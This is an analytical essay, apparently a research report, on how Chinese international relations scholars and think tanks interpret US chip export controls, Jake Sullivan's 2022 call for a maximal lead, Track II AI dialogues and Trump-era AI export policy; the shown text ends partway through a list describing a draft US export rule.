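# How Chinese international relations scholars interpret the US–China AI competition

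## Who are these scholars, and how freely do they write?

The United States and China have been rivals in artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. US officials have restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and Chinese officials say the Americans are trying to hold their country back. A fairly small group of Chinese international relations specialists writes about what Washington wants and how China should respond. Most work at universities and research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. They publish in Chinese and English, several meet American counterparts regularly, and some advise Chinese ministries, so foreign readers often treat their work as a guide to official thinking. Its reliability as a guide depends on who employs them, what they can safely publish, and which of their texts reach readers abroad.

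### Terms and dates

Containment is a policy meant to limit another state's power. Chinese authors use the word for American technology restrictions, and US officials generally reject it. The restrictions are mostly export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods, such as advanced chips, to a given country or firm, and the government often refuses to grant one. The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning very strict restrictions on a few critical technologies. Decoupling goes further by deliberately cutting economic and technological ties between two countries. China's policy of technological self-reliance aims to make critical technologies at home so that no other state can cut them off.

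Chinese scholars tend to discuss the restrictions together with American support for the domestic AI industry. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), follows American policy documents up to November 2025. The introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha.cn interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, starts with the measures against the telecoms company Huawei. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University commented on a congressional report in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) extends the record to September 2026. The sequence below combines the events in these sources with the main chip rules.

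- February 2019: President Trump signs an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI.
- May 2019: The Commerce Department puts Huawei on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology.
- September 2022: National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan calls for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.
- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
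- October 2023: The department tightens those rules to catch chips designed to fall just below the first limits.
- January 2025: President Biden signs an executive order on building AI data centres.
- July 2025: The second Trump administration publishes *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan, with several executive orders.
- November 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI models in federal science.
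- Spring 2026: The House Select Committee on China accuses Beijing of buying and stealing its way to advanced AI.
- June 2026: The Trump administration issues an executive order and a memorandum on AI security.
- By August 2026: The administration reportedly weighs a ban on Chinese large models.
- By September 2026: It restricts imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters.
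- By early September 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floats sanctions on Chinese AI companies in a dispute over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another.

### The institutions and their ties to the state

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing in November 2018. Xiao Qian is its deputy director. Sun Chenghao is a fellow there and heads its programme on the United States and Europe, according to *Sun Chenghao*, a biography published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The centre's best-known figure is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Fu as its leader, but the centre's own notices name Da Wei as director. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, CISS states that it takes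 on research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Yan Xuetong, perhaps the most widely read Chinese theorist of international relations, is also at Tsinghua but made his career at its Institute of International Relations, where he was dean for many years.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) stand much closer to the state. Li Yan directs the institutes' work on science, technology and cyber security, according to the author's note on China-US Focus, a website of policy essays. CICIR is reportedly linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. The best single piece of evidence is a January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a journal of China's official Xinhua news agency, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. The article appears in the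 Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), which US government analysts compiled from published media. The analysts called the article a rare exception, since Chinese media seldom acknowledged the tie and CICIR's own website did not specify it.

Much of the other material in that profile is weaker. Two Hong Kong magazines disagreed over whether CICIR was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau", and the analysts warned that both tended to sensationalise. The American scholar David Shambaugh, whom they also cite, placed CICIR bureaucratically under the Communist Party's top foreign policy body, with the ministry providing most of its funding. One former CICIR president, Geng Huichang, later became minister of state security, but the analysts found no other senior official who had worked at both places. In the more recent *Counter-Espionage and State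 Security*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens (2025) describes CICIR as affiliated with the ministry and says it houses China's flagship research institute on Xi Jinping's "comprehensive state security concept". The affiliation is therefore well supported, but the exact chain of command is less clear, and none of this evidence shows whether intelligence officials read or approve an essay by Li Yan before it appears.

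CICIR's researchers also write for the government. In 2011, its website listed submitting results to "relevant government departments" among its functions. One such internal report, which *China's think tanks* (Lee, 2020) attributes to CICIR, became known in 2020. It warned that hostility to China after the coronavirus outbreak could lead to confrontation with the United States. CICIR's published essays may therefore be less candid than its internal reports.

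Wang Jisi and Qi Haotian are at Peking University. Wang, a senior specialist on the United States, was the founding president of its Institute of International and Strategic Studies. Qi is an associate professor and deputy head of the security studies department in the School of International Studies. Fudan University in Shanghai employs Cai Cuihong, a deputy centre director who studies American technology policy; Shen Yi, who studies the politics of cyberspace; and Xin Qiang, a specialist on US–China relations and Taiwan. Lu Chuanying is a professor and vice dean at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Di Dongsheng is a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing. According to the translators' biography in *China's AI Strategy*, Di has frequent exchanges with officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and at the foreign and industry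 ministries.

The party influences these universities, even though they are not ministry offices. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, explain that university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national objectives. They also describe academics as a main conduit for policy ideas, with some advising high-level leaders. A scholar who hopes to persuade officials therefore has a reason to write in terms that officials can accept.

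These scholars also know one another. In January 2026 CISS (2026) held a forum on AI and international security with nearly 30 experts, including scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan, Tongji, CICIR and the military's National Defense University. When several of them make the same point in the same month, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

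### What they can and cannot say

These scholars write within limits. In 2022, for example, Wang Jisi's institute withdrew a report on technological decoupling soon after publishing it. Yet the published texts contain more criticism than a reader might expect. Xiao's September 2026 essay faults both capitals for contradictory policies and observes that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the official AI talks that the two presidents agreed to start in May. Lu credits China's approach to advanced AI with stability but also lists its drawbacks, which are that coordination is getting harder and that nobody can schedule breakthroughs. Qi reports the official position that China does not seek an AI arms race, then writes that neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI.

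Di writes the most freely in some respects. Writing for a Chinese readership, Di predicts that AI will destroy jobs without replacing them and divide humanity into people who control AI and people whom it controls. Di then proposes judging whether a country is genuinely socialist, nakedly capitalist or a "sham form of socialism" by how far apart the lives of those two groups are. Di could presumably publish this because the passage uses Marxist vocabulary and doesn't name any country as the sham.

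All of these remarks concern execution, costs or consequences. None of them blames a Chinese leader or disputes a national goal such as self-reliance. Scholars seem to have room to argue about how China should pursue its aims, but much less room to question the aims themselves. Criticism of Chinese policy in these writings therefore deserves some weight, because its author took a small risk in making it. Silence is much weaker evidence of a scholar's views, since someone who never questions an official position may agree with it or may have judged the subject unwise to discuss.

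### How their views reach readers

Chinese scholars publish their longest arguments in academic journals, written for colleagues and officials. Sun has written for *Contemporary Asia-Pacific Studies* and *The Chinese Journal of American Studies*, among others. CICIR publishes its own monthly, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi*, and an English counterpart, *Contemporary International Relations*. The Open Source Center found that 53 percent of the articles on foreign subjects in the Chinese edition between June 2009 and December 2010 dealt with the United States, as did 60 percent in the English edition. The count is old, but it shows how much attention the United States receives. Because these scholars specialize in America, their journals cover American motives much more fully than Chinese ones. Sun, at least, also reaches a mass audience through social media, with about 900,000 followers on the Chinese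 platform Weibo.

Policy reports respond to current events. CISS published its June 2026 collection the month after Trump and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. The introduction repeats the language of the summit, and four of the five chapters propose forms of cooperation. The authors may well believe what they wrote, but it also suited the political moment, and they might choose a different emphasis in a month of new sanctions.

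These scholars write their English essays for Americans and often offer them advice. In one written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao urges "a shift in mindset" on Washington and warns against seeing all AI governance through "technological containment". The China–United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong publishes China-US Focus, which runs such pieces alongside essays by Western academics and Jake Sullivan. The same text can also appear in several places. China-US Focus ran Qi's chapter for the CISS collection as *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), so the two publications count as only one argument.

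State media quote scholars briefly, usually in support of an event or a policy. A typical example is the Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), which covers a meeting of officials, scholars and business people that the Communist Party's International Department co-hosted. It reports a speech by the department's head alongside comments from two Chinese academics, one of them Wang Yiwei of Renmin University. Both academics praised the meeting as a useful bridge, and the reporter quoted nobody who doubted it. Commercial outlets have preferences too. In the introduction to Guancha.cn's interview with Cai, the editors, not Cai, describe American alarm over Chinese models as "something close to panic".

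Xiao's September 2026 essay allows a direct comparison of what one of these scholars tells foreign and Chinese readers, because it appeared in English in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* and CISS then posted a Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026). The Chinese title means roughly "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety" and drops the English words "Despite Mutual Distrust". The English text calls it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation on the subject, while the Chinese text drops this reproach to the two governments and says that the gap has drawn the world's attention. The translation also unavoidably replaces "safety and security" with the single word *anquan*, which covers both accidents and hostile threats.

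These changes affect the tone, but the opening argument is the same. CISS labels the translation as for reference only and prints the English original below it, so Chinese readers can compare the two. The centre's June 2026 collection follows a similar pattern. Its Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, has almost the same introduction as the English one, but the chapter titles differ slightly. The Chinese title of Sun's chapter on expanding cooperation refers to making the cake of cooperation bigger, and that of a chapter on disinformation by the CISS fellow Dong Ting omits the words "Beyond Accusation".

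Neither pair supports the suspicion of a double message, but neither tests it severely, because CISS was addressing both audiences at once. Texts written only for Chinese readers can sound quite different. Di's essay, published in a Renmin University monthly report in September 2025, and a passage by Sun in the English collection both discuss the spread of Chinese open-source AI, which anyone may download and adapt, to developing countries. Sun presents open-source technology as a way to narrow the gap between the Global North and the Global South. Di recommends using subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to win those markets, at a loss if necessary, with a "land-grabbing mentality". The two may simply disagree, but Di's sentence seems unlikely to appear in a paper meant to reassure Americans.

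Foreign editors also have their own reasons for choosing a text, and their treatment of Di's essay favours what is striking, especially what sounds like strategy. The original title was "Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". The newsletter Sinification, which translated the essay, took its headline from a comparison in the first part, Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", and placed the sentence about subsidies and diplomatic pressure beneath it. The essay also has long passages on a coming stock-market crash, graduate unemployment and a café run by two robotic arms. The translation is careful, with Chinese phrases in brackets where the meaning is delicate, and an analyst's introduction puts the essay in context.

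The translation project of CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds labels that a Chinese reader would not see. It introduces CICIR as a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security with "significant influence" on the leadership's thinking about foreign policy. This label is useful, but it can lead an American reader to treat any CICIR article as evidence of what the leadership thinks, when the author may only be taking part in an academic debate.

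### The CISS–Brookings dialogue

Several of these scholars also speak to Americans in person through Track II dialogue, which consists of unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers of two countries. Track I is formal contact between governments, and Track 1.5 mixes officials with private participants, as in the Beijing meeting reported in the *Global Times*.

The longest-running Track II channel on AI and security that has public records is between CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington. It began in October 2019. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded it, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. At a Brookings event in January 2025, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who leads the American side, said there had been 11 rounds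 (Brookings, 2025). The thirteenth took place in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The fourteenth was in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 people present. Its agenda included the meaning of "loss of control", the ranking of AI risks, and misuse by non-state groups, according to CISS (2026). CISS and Brookings met again in Geneva on 17 June.

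Much of the work concerns terminology. At the ninth round, in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Each side set out what its own government's agencies had published, and the teams compared the results without trying to agree on shared definitions. Brookings also reported that by that spring the teams had found some common ground, agreeing that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both delegations have since published together in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, introduced by Sisson.

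In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of quiet dialogue had made the agreement possible. As a participant, Shanahan has a stake in saying so, and the statement also suited both governments. But the timing fits his claim, since the experts reached the same position several months before the presidents did.

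David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He added that governments keep "total deniability" over whatever the experts propose, which makes the dialogue useful to them. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, told KPBS that the administration used Track II meetings to float ideas about restoring military contacts before it negotiated on them formally.

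Chinese ministries could use CISS in the same way. In the September 2026 essay, Xiao proposes that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI incidents. The idea may be Xiao's own, may have come out of a round of talks in Munich, or may be something an official wanted to see in print before committing to it. Officials can deny involvement because outsiders cannot tell which is true. A Chinese scholar who thought talking to Americans about AI was pointless would also be unlikely to attend such talks for seven years, so CISS authors are probably closer to the cooperative end of Chinese opinion than to the middle.

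## How did they read the 2022 call for "as large of a lead as possible"?

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group. In the text the White House published, he set out a technology strategy in four parts: investing in science and industry, attracting skilled people, protecting American advantages, and working with allies. In the third part, he discussed export controls. He said the United States used to apply a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that this was no longer enough. For foundational technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

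Logic chips do calculations and memory chips store data. Sullivan mentioned AI earlier in the speech, not in this passage. He listed three families of technology that he expected to matter most over the coming decade: computing (including microelectronics, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy. He called leadership in each a national security imperative. Anyone who quotes the sentence as a pledge about AI is therefore joining two passages that Sullivan did not explicitly connect. That reading is reasonable, because companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), and "such as" leaves room for more than chips.

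Sullivan then turned immediately to Russia, saying that American and allied restrictions had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He said export controls could therefore be "more than just a preventative tool" and could impose costs on adversaries and eventually weaken their forces. He did not name China in either passage, though near the end he spoke of "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". A Chinese analyst reading the text would have found a call for the largest possible lead, followed directly by praise for export controls as a way to hurt an enemy.

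### What a maximal lead means for the country behind

Suppose American firms make tenth-generation chips and Washington lets Chinese customers buy the eighth generation. Under a sliding scale, Washington would allow sales of the tenth generation once American firms reach the twelfth. China would stay two generations behind, but it would keep getting better chips, and its companies could plan around the delay. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise the limit just because American chips improve. By that standard, the policy is working if China still has only the eighth generation when American firms reach the twelfth, because the gap has doubled.

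Under the new standard, every advance a Chinese factory makes on its own shrinks the American lead, which gives Washington a reason to restrict the machines, software and engineers the factory needs, as well as finished chips. China cannot meet this standard by behaving differently, because the standard depends only on the size of the gap.

The word "possible" sets some limit, since export controls cost American firms sales and foreign suppliers may step in. The United States can also lengthen its lead by improving faster, and most of Sullivan's speech was about that. But the sentence comes from the part about export controls, which don't make American chips better. They work by withholding technology from a rival, so a larger lead in that passage means slowing the rival down.

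Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, repeated the point two weeks later. At an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he said that in some critical technologies the United States had to "try to extend absolute advantage". He explained that officials looked for technologies that are hard to copy, and saw no sense in restricting something that China could replicate overnight or buy from another country's firm. Copying chipmaking machines, in particular, would take China a great deal of money and time.

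A week after that, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted high-performance chips and computers, along with certain chip-manufacturing equipment and software. It also stopped American citizens, green-card holders and companies from helping to develop or produce specified chips in China. Qin Yubin and Jiang Tianjiao (2023), both at Fudan, summarise these rules in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* ("The Biden administration's techno-geopolitical competition with China") and describe them as a complete upgrade of the earlier chip ban.

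American commentators immediately connected the chip export rules with Sullivan's speech. Four days after the rules came out, Schneider and Zhang (2022) called the new approach the "Sullivan Tech Doctrine" in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) said that Washington had previously blocked exports that had a likely military use or would erode an American edge in commercial technology with military applications, while the new rules were meant to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) added that Washington had acted without the support of any other country.

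The speech probably did not cause the controls. The new rules ran to more than 100 pages, and officials are unlikely to have drafted them in the three weeks between the speech and their release. On 1 September, officials had already told the chip designer Nvidia to stop exporting two of its best processors to China. Sullivan was more likely explaining a decision the administration had largely made.

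### An account of American strategy from before the speech

Two Fudan scholars, Shen Yi and the doctoral student Mo Fei, formed their view of American aims before Sullivan spoke, although their paper looks like a response because it appeared in CICIR's English journal in November/December 2022. In *The Biden Administration's Scientific and Technological Competition Strategy toward China*, Shen and Mo (2022) mention neither the speech nor the October rules. They consulted their web sources in July, and the latest event they describe is the order to Nvidia. The Chinese original came out in the ninth issue of CICIR's monthly for 2022, according to a footnote by Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025) in *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* ("America's strategy of turning technology competition with China into war").

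They started from a May 2022 speech in which Secretary of State Antony Blinken summed up China policy as "invest, align, compete". In their reading, Washington would invest to make America strong, align with allies to get things under control, and compete "to weaken China". They saw competition as decoupling under another name. To support this, they cited a Chinese vice foreign minister's remark that American talk of competition was a "narrative trap", which shows how closely they followed the official line on that point.

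Elsewhere, Shen and Mo were milder. They thought Biden's team was more professional than Trump's, more aware of how much the two economies depended on each other, and more interested in building American strength than in slowing China in the short term. They expected the emphasis to move from holding back Chinese progress to "maximizing U.S. leadership in global S&T" (science and technology). Sullivan used similar wording weeks later, but Shen and Mo meant nearly the opposite of what his sentence means in the speech, because they expected America to enlarge its lead mainly through its own efforts.

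They also doubted that Washington could get what it wanted, and listed five contradictions in its strategy:

- **Expectations and results.** American measures had slowed China and raised its costs, but China still rose from 17th in the Global Innovation Index in 2018 to 12th in 2021.
- **Means and objectives.** American telecoms firms asked for about $5.6 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, and the government had budgeted $1.9 billion.
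- **Strategy and domestic politics.** The Senate's Republican leader threatened to block an innovation bill because of a quarrel over climate, taxes and drug prices.
- **Restrictions and innovation.** American technology firms pay for new research partly out of profits they make in China.
- **American priorities and allied interests.** The Dutch government and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, had not agreed to further limits on sales to China.

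In listing these contradictions, Shen and Mo were in effect estimating how large a lead was "possible", and their estimate has held up unevenly. The Dutch government brought in licensing for some of those machines in 2023, so allied resistance was weaker than they hoped. The innovation index measures a whole national system, so it is weak evidence about the chips that Washington most wanted to deny China. Their article has better evidence elsewhere, in the fall of Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments from 20 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to 4 percent in the first quarter of 2021, after the United States cut its access to chips. Shen and Mo concluded that Washington could not stop China's technological rise but could do great harm to individual firms, and that it had "ample resources to restrict" even where it lacked the money to build.

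That conclusion fitted the October rules well, and so did their forecast that pressure from both parties would push Biden towards tougher measures. Their description of his policy as "more targeted and limited" decoupling fitted less well, as did their "cautiously optimistic" ending, which suggested that Washington might drop its restrictions once China had caught up. A government that seeks the largest possible lead would presumably try to prevent China from catching up.

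### Who quotes the sentence itself?

Chinese scholars seem to quote Sullivan's sentence rarely, at least in journals that foreign readers can easily reach. The clearest case is a 2023 article on American efforts to contain and suppress China's chip industry, *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压*, by Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies. Zhao cites the White House text of the speech in a footnote and paraphrases Sullivan as saying that merely staying ahead is not enough for the United States, which needs to widen the technological gap with its rival as far as possible.

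The paraphrase is fair, with two small changes. Sullivan spoke of maintaining a lead, while Zhao's verb, *lada*, means to widen or stretch. Zhao also leaves out the reference to logic and memory chips here, although the whole article is about chips. Together, the changes make the sentence sound a little more aggressive and more general. The first change is hard to fault in context, because someone who rejects a two-generation lead as too small must want a wider one.

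Zhao saw the speech as an important change in American strategic thinking. In Zhao's reading, Washington would put more obstacles in the way of Chinese research and might even try to "push back" progress that China had already made. That goes beyond anything Sullivan said about China, and Zhao supports it with an article from the American magazine *Foreign Policy* dated three weeks after the October rules. Zhao's description of the rules also relies on a Western analyst, Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs a European think tank. He had written that Washington was abandoning the sliding scale and seeking the widest possible American lead, partly at the expense of European makers of chip equipment. By 2023, Zhao was interpreting Sullivan's sentence through later events and Western analysis.

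Zhao reports the American case for a longer lead, even though American firms already had 47 percent of the world chip market in 2020 and mainland China had 5 percent. According to Zhao, the United States imported 90 percent of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and officials such as Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo feared being unable to equip their own armed forces if the supply stopped. Zhao presents this as Washington's view and doesn't endorse it. Zhao argues that the United States found under Trump that it could not suppress China in every field, so it picked a few that it had to win, including AI, and concluded that it must first win in chips.

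*美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制* ("The US government's chip export controls, 2022 to 2024"), published by Wang Jisi's old institute at Peking University, includes AI in the quotation itself. It contains a Chinese translation of an article by Harithas and Schumacher, two US-based analysts at CSIS. In the opening lines, they write that Sullivan declared the largest possible lead in AI and other key technologies an urgent matter of national security. They then describe the 2022 controls as an attempt to strangle China's AI ambitions. The institute's editor makes a similar claim in a short introduction, writing that Washington wants to use chip controls to choke off the momentum of Chinese AI. A Chinese reader of this document would find the harshest version of American intentions in the words of mainstream Washington researchers.

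The state newspaper *China Daily* also noticed the speech. Its editorial of 24 October 2022, *Banning tech exports to China counterproductive*, cited Sullivan's list of three technology families while attacking a reported plan to extend controls to quantum computing and AI. The editorial is some evidence that the speech circulated in Beijing, though it is not a scholarly source.

### Small yard, high fence

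Most Chinese commentary from these years is about American technology policy in general, usually under the label "small yard, high fence". We can learn from it what scholars thought of the policy, but not how they read Sullivan's sentence.

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua gave an interview on the subject in July 2023. The published summary, *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023), describes the American aim as curbing China's high-tech projects and disrupting its research cooperation with other countries, which is different from simply decoupling from its economy. The wording is the newspaper's, so it is limited evidence, but the distinction is useful. A country that did all it could to hold back Chinese computing would not be decoupling if it still traded heavily with China in clothes and soybeans.

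The economists Gu Xueming and Liu Yiming offered a more developed theory in *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, a November 2022 paper translated by CSIS. They argue that the two countries are fighting for "technology power", which consists of three kinds of power that support one another. Technological power comes from controlling advanced technologies that others need, and gives a state military deterrence and economic advantage. Institutional power is the ability to set standards and international rules. Interpretative power is the ability to persuade others that the state's actions are legitimate, for instance by calling them fair trade. On this theory, the United States would want a lead in chips even without a particular military worry, because the lead also helps it write the rules and justify them.

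Gu and Liu class export controls as "defensive" and industrial subsidies as "offensive", while Cai and Wang, writing in 2025, do the reverse. Cai and Wang call the subsidies defensive because they build up America's own strength. They see the controls as an offensive weapon of the kind that military theorists call denial, which destroys an opponent's ability to fight. Gu and Liu do say the controls are intended to raise the cost of innovation for China, but they present Washington as guarding something it has, whereas Cai and Wang present it as attacking. The October 2022 rules and two more years of restrictions may explain some of the difference, and so may the fact that Gu and Liu are economists writing in a trade journal.

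The international relations specialists' opinions vary widely, even though Shen, Zhao and Cai are all professors at Fudan. They agree that Washington wants to keep China behind, but Shen and Mo expected it to rely mainly on its own growth, Zhao suspected it of trying to undo Chinese progress, and Cai and Wang see a technology war.

### Did the yard stay small?

American officials answer that the controls are narrow and serve national security. Sullivan has made this case most fully since leaving office. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he still calls "small yard, high fence" the best approach. He opposes full decoupling and points out that trade in goods such as farm products has benefited American families. Chhabra's 2022 tests partly support him, since they would rule out controls on anything China can easily make or buy elsewhere.

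Chinese scholars object that the yard keeps growing. Shen and Mo write that Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two researchers at the New America think tank, first applied the phrase "small yard, high fence" to China in 2018. Gu and Liu report that Sacks set three conditions a year later for putting a technology in the yard: it has close military links, China is relatively short of it, and the United States is at the cutting edge. Under these conditions, a technology should leave the yard when China catches up. Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" gave officials a reason to keep it in.

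Some of the growth in controls since then has come from stricter rules on the same goods, advanced AI chips. After October 2022, Nvidia designed a slower processor for China, the A800, to stay within the limits. American officials worried that Chinese engineers could combine many weaker chips to do the work of stronger ones, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules.

Other examples fit the idea of a small yard less well. Shen and Mo saw a sign of restraint in August 2021, when Washington had licensed sales of chips to Huawei for video screens and sensors in cars. Cai and Wang describe the opposite in 2024. After Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel processor that could run AI programs, the United States withdrew the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm had been supplying the company, although a laptop is far from being a weapon. Cai and Wang also point to the rules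 on the worldwide spread of AI technology that the Biden administration issued just before it left office, which extended American licensing far beyond China. The Trump administration withdrew those rules a few months later, so Washington has occasionally narrowed its controls as well.

Some of the Chinese evidence is weak. Cai and Wang emphasize the official American lists of critical and emerging technologies, which have grown more detailed since 2020 and now include even farming. But the US government uses these lists to decide which technologies to fund as well as which to protect, and a listed technology is not necessarily banned from sale to China. Raw counts of blacklisted firms are also misleading. Qin and Jiang found 639 Chinese companies on the Entity List in March 2023, but the Biden administration had added only somewhat more than 155 of them. Most were therefore listed before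 "small yard, high fence" became official policy.

In chips and computing, though, the objection is well founded, and some Western analysts share it. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that an effort to guard a narrow set of technologies gradually widened to cover large parts of both industries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds the same tendency in CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The expansion of CoCom's controls weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect.

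The Cold War case suggests that export controls tend to grow whoever runs them, because each rule leaves a gap, companies design products to fit through it, and officials write a broader rule. If so, the growth of American controls does not prove, as Chinese authors infer, that officials were hiding their aims when they promised a small yard. Whether Washington planned the loss makes little difference to a Chinese company that loses its supplier. The economic damage to the United States might eventually stop the expansion. Gu and Liu cite an estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China would reduce American chip firms' revenue by 37 percent and eliminate between 15,000 and 40,000 American jobs.

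The two sides also measure the yard differently. Americans who call it small count the products inside it, which are few compared with everything the two countries trade, while Chinese critics count what those products make possible. Sullivan's own argument in *The Tech High Ground* supports the critics. He writes that advanced chips provide the computing power for a lasting lead in AI, and that such a lead would speed up progress in virtually every other field of science and military power. If he is right, restricting a handful of chips slows China in almost all of these fields. He also says that the yard should hold technologies that will define "national security and strategic competition", and "strategic competition" covers much more than defence.

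Sullivan still defends the policy. He writes that relaxing controls on advanced computing would mean surrendering one of the most decisive advantages of America and its allies. He also rejects the complaint that the controls backfired by driving China to make its own chips, arguing that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority before anyone in Washington contemplated the controls. But he has changed how he describes the contest since the 2022 speech. He now calls it misleading to imagine a race to a finish line, says that the point is not simply to "beat" China, and wants a minimum of stability in the relationship. He means this to be reassuring, but he also writes that the contest "has no end date", and a Chinese reader who remembers the 2022 call could conclude that the restrictions are also indefinite.

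In another essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) makes clear that he wanted a lead in AI as well as in chips. He says that as national security adviser he "worked hard to ensure that the US maintained its lead on AI", so Chinese authors who took the 2022 speech that way had understood him correctly. He also urges regular, senior-level talks between the two governments on the dangers of AI, and calls it deeply irresponsible for them to race ahead without talking. He cites the "extreme export controls" that China placed on rare earths in the autumn of 2025 as evidence of how sharp the competition has become, but does not mention the American controls on chips.

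## What do they think Washington has wanted since 2025?

Sullivan's 2022 speech dealt with what America should withhold from China. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration kept most of the chip controls but also sought to sell American AI to the rest of the world and, within limits, to China. Chinese scholars trying to explain this combination generally agree that Washington still wants to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about how it hopes to do so and whether it is following a plan.

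Cai Cuihong of Fudan told Guancha.cn in August 2026 that American policy has passed through three stages, one for each administration since 2017. In the first Trump term, officials asked who might obtain a given technology and acted case by case, such as by blacklisting Huawei. AI was one of several technologies that concerned them. The Biden administration asked what limits a country's AI development and tried to control each step of it: chip design, chip fabrication, software tools, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory used by AI chips) and model training. In the second Trump term, Cai sees a contest over whose AI systems the rest of the world adopts.

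These stages overlap more than Cai's summary suggests, and may be better understood as layers. Biden's officials already considered other countries' choices when they wrote their rules on the worldwide spread of AI technology, and the Trump administration added a large Biden-style restriction three months after the interview. Still, Cai has identified a real change in what counts as losing. In the first two stages, America loses when China obtains or makes a technology. In the third, it can also lose when a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi chooses a Chinese model, even if the American one is better.

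### A world that runs on American AI

The clearest evidence for Cai's third stage is the AI action plan of July 2025, in which the administration proposed exporting the "full stack" of American AI to allies and partners: chips, data centres, models, software, applications and technical standards. Zhao Minghao, who in 2023 suspected Washington of wanting to undo Chinese progress, now gives more weight to this export effort. In *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, Zhao (2026) wrote that American policy had moved from governing risks to speeding up innovation, and that Washington was promoting its full stack among allies.

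Yao Xu and Li Chenyao give a much more detailed account in CGAIG's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). CGAIG is Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, so its agreement with Cai is not independent support. Yao and Li compare two initiatives from March 2026. One was a draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to press leaks, BIS would have sorted buyers around the world by how many top Nvidia processors they wanted:

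- **Fewer than 1,000.** Buyers would get a limited exemption, probably with detailed checks on who they were and where their money came from.
- **More than 1,000.** Buyers would need prior approval, and might have to reveal their business model and who was renting their computers.
- **More than 200,000 for one owner.** The host government would have to give security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI.

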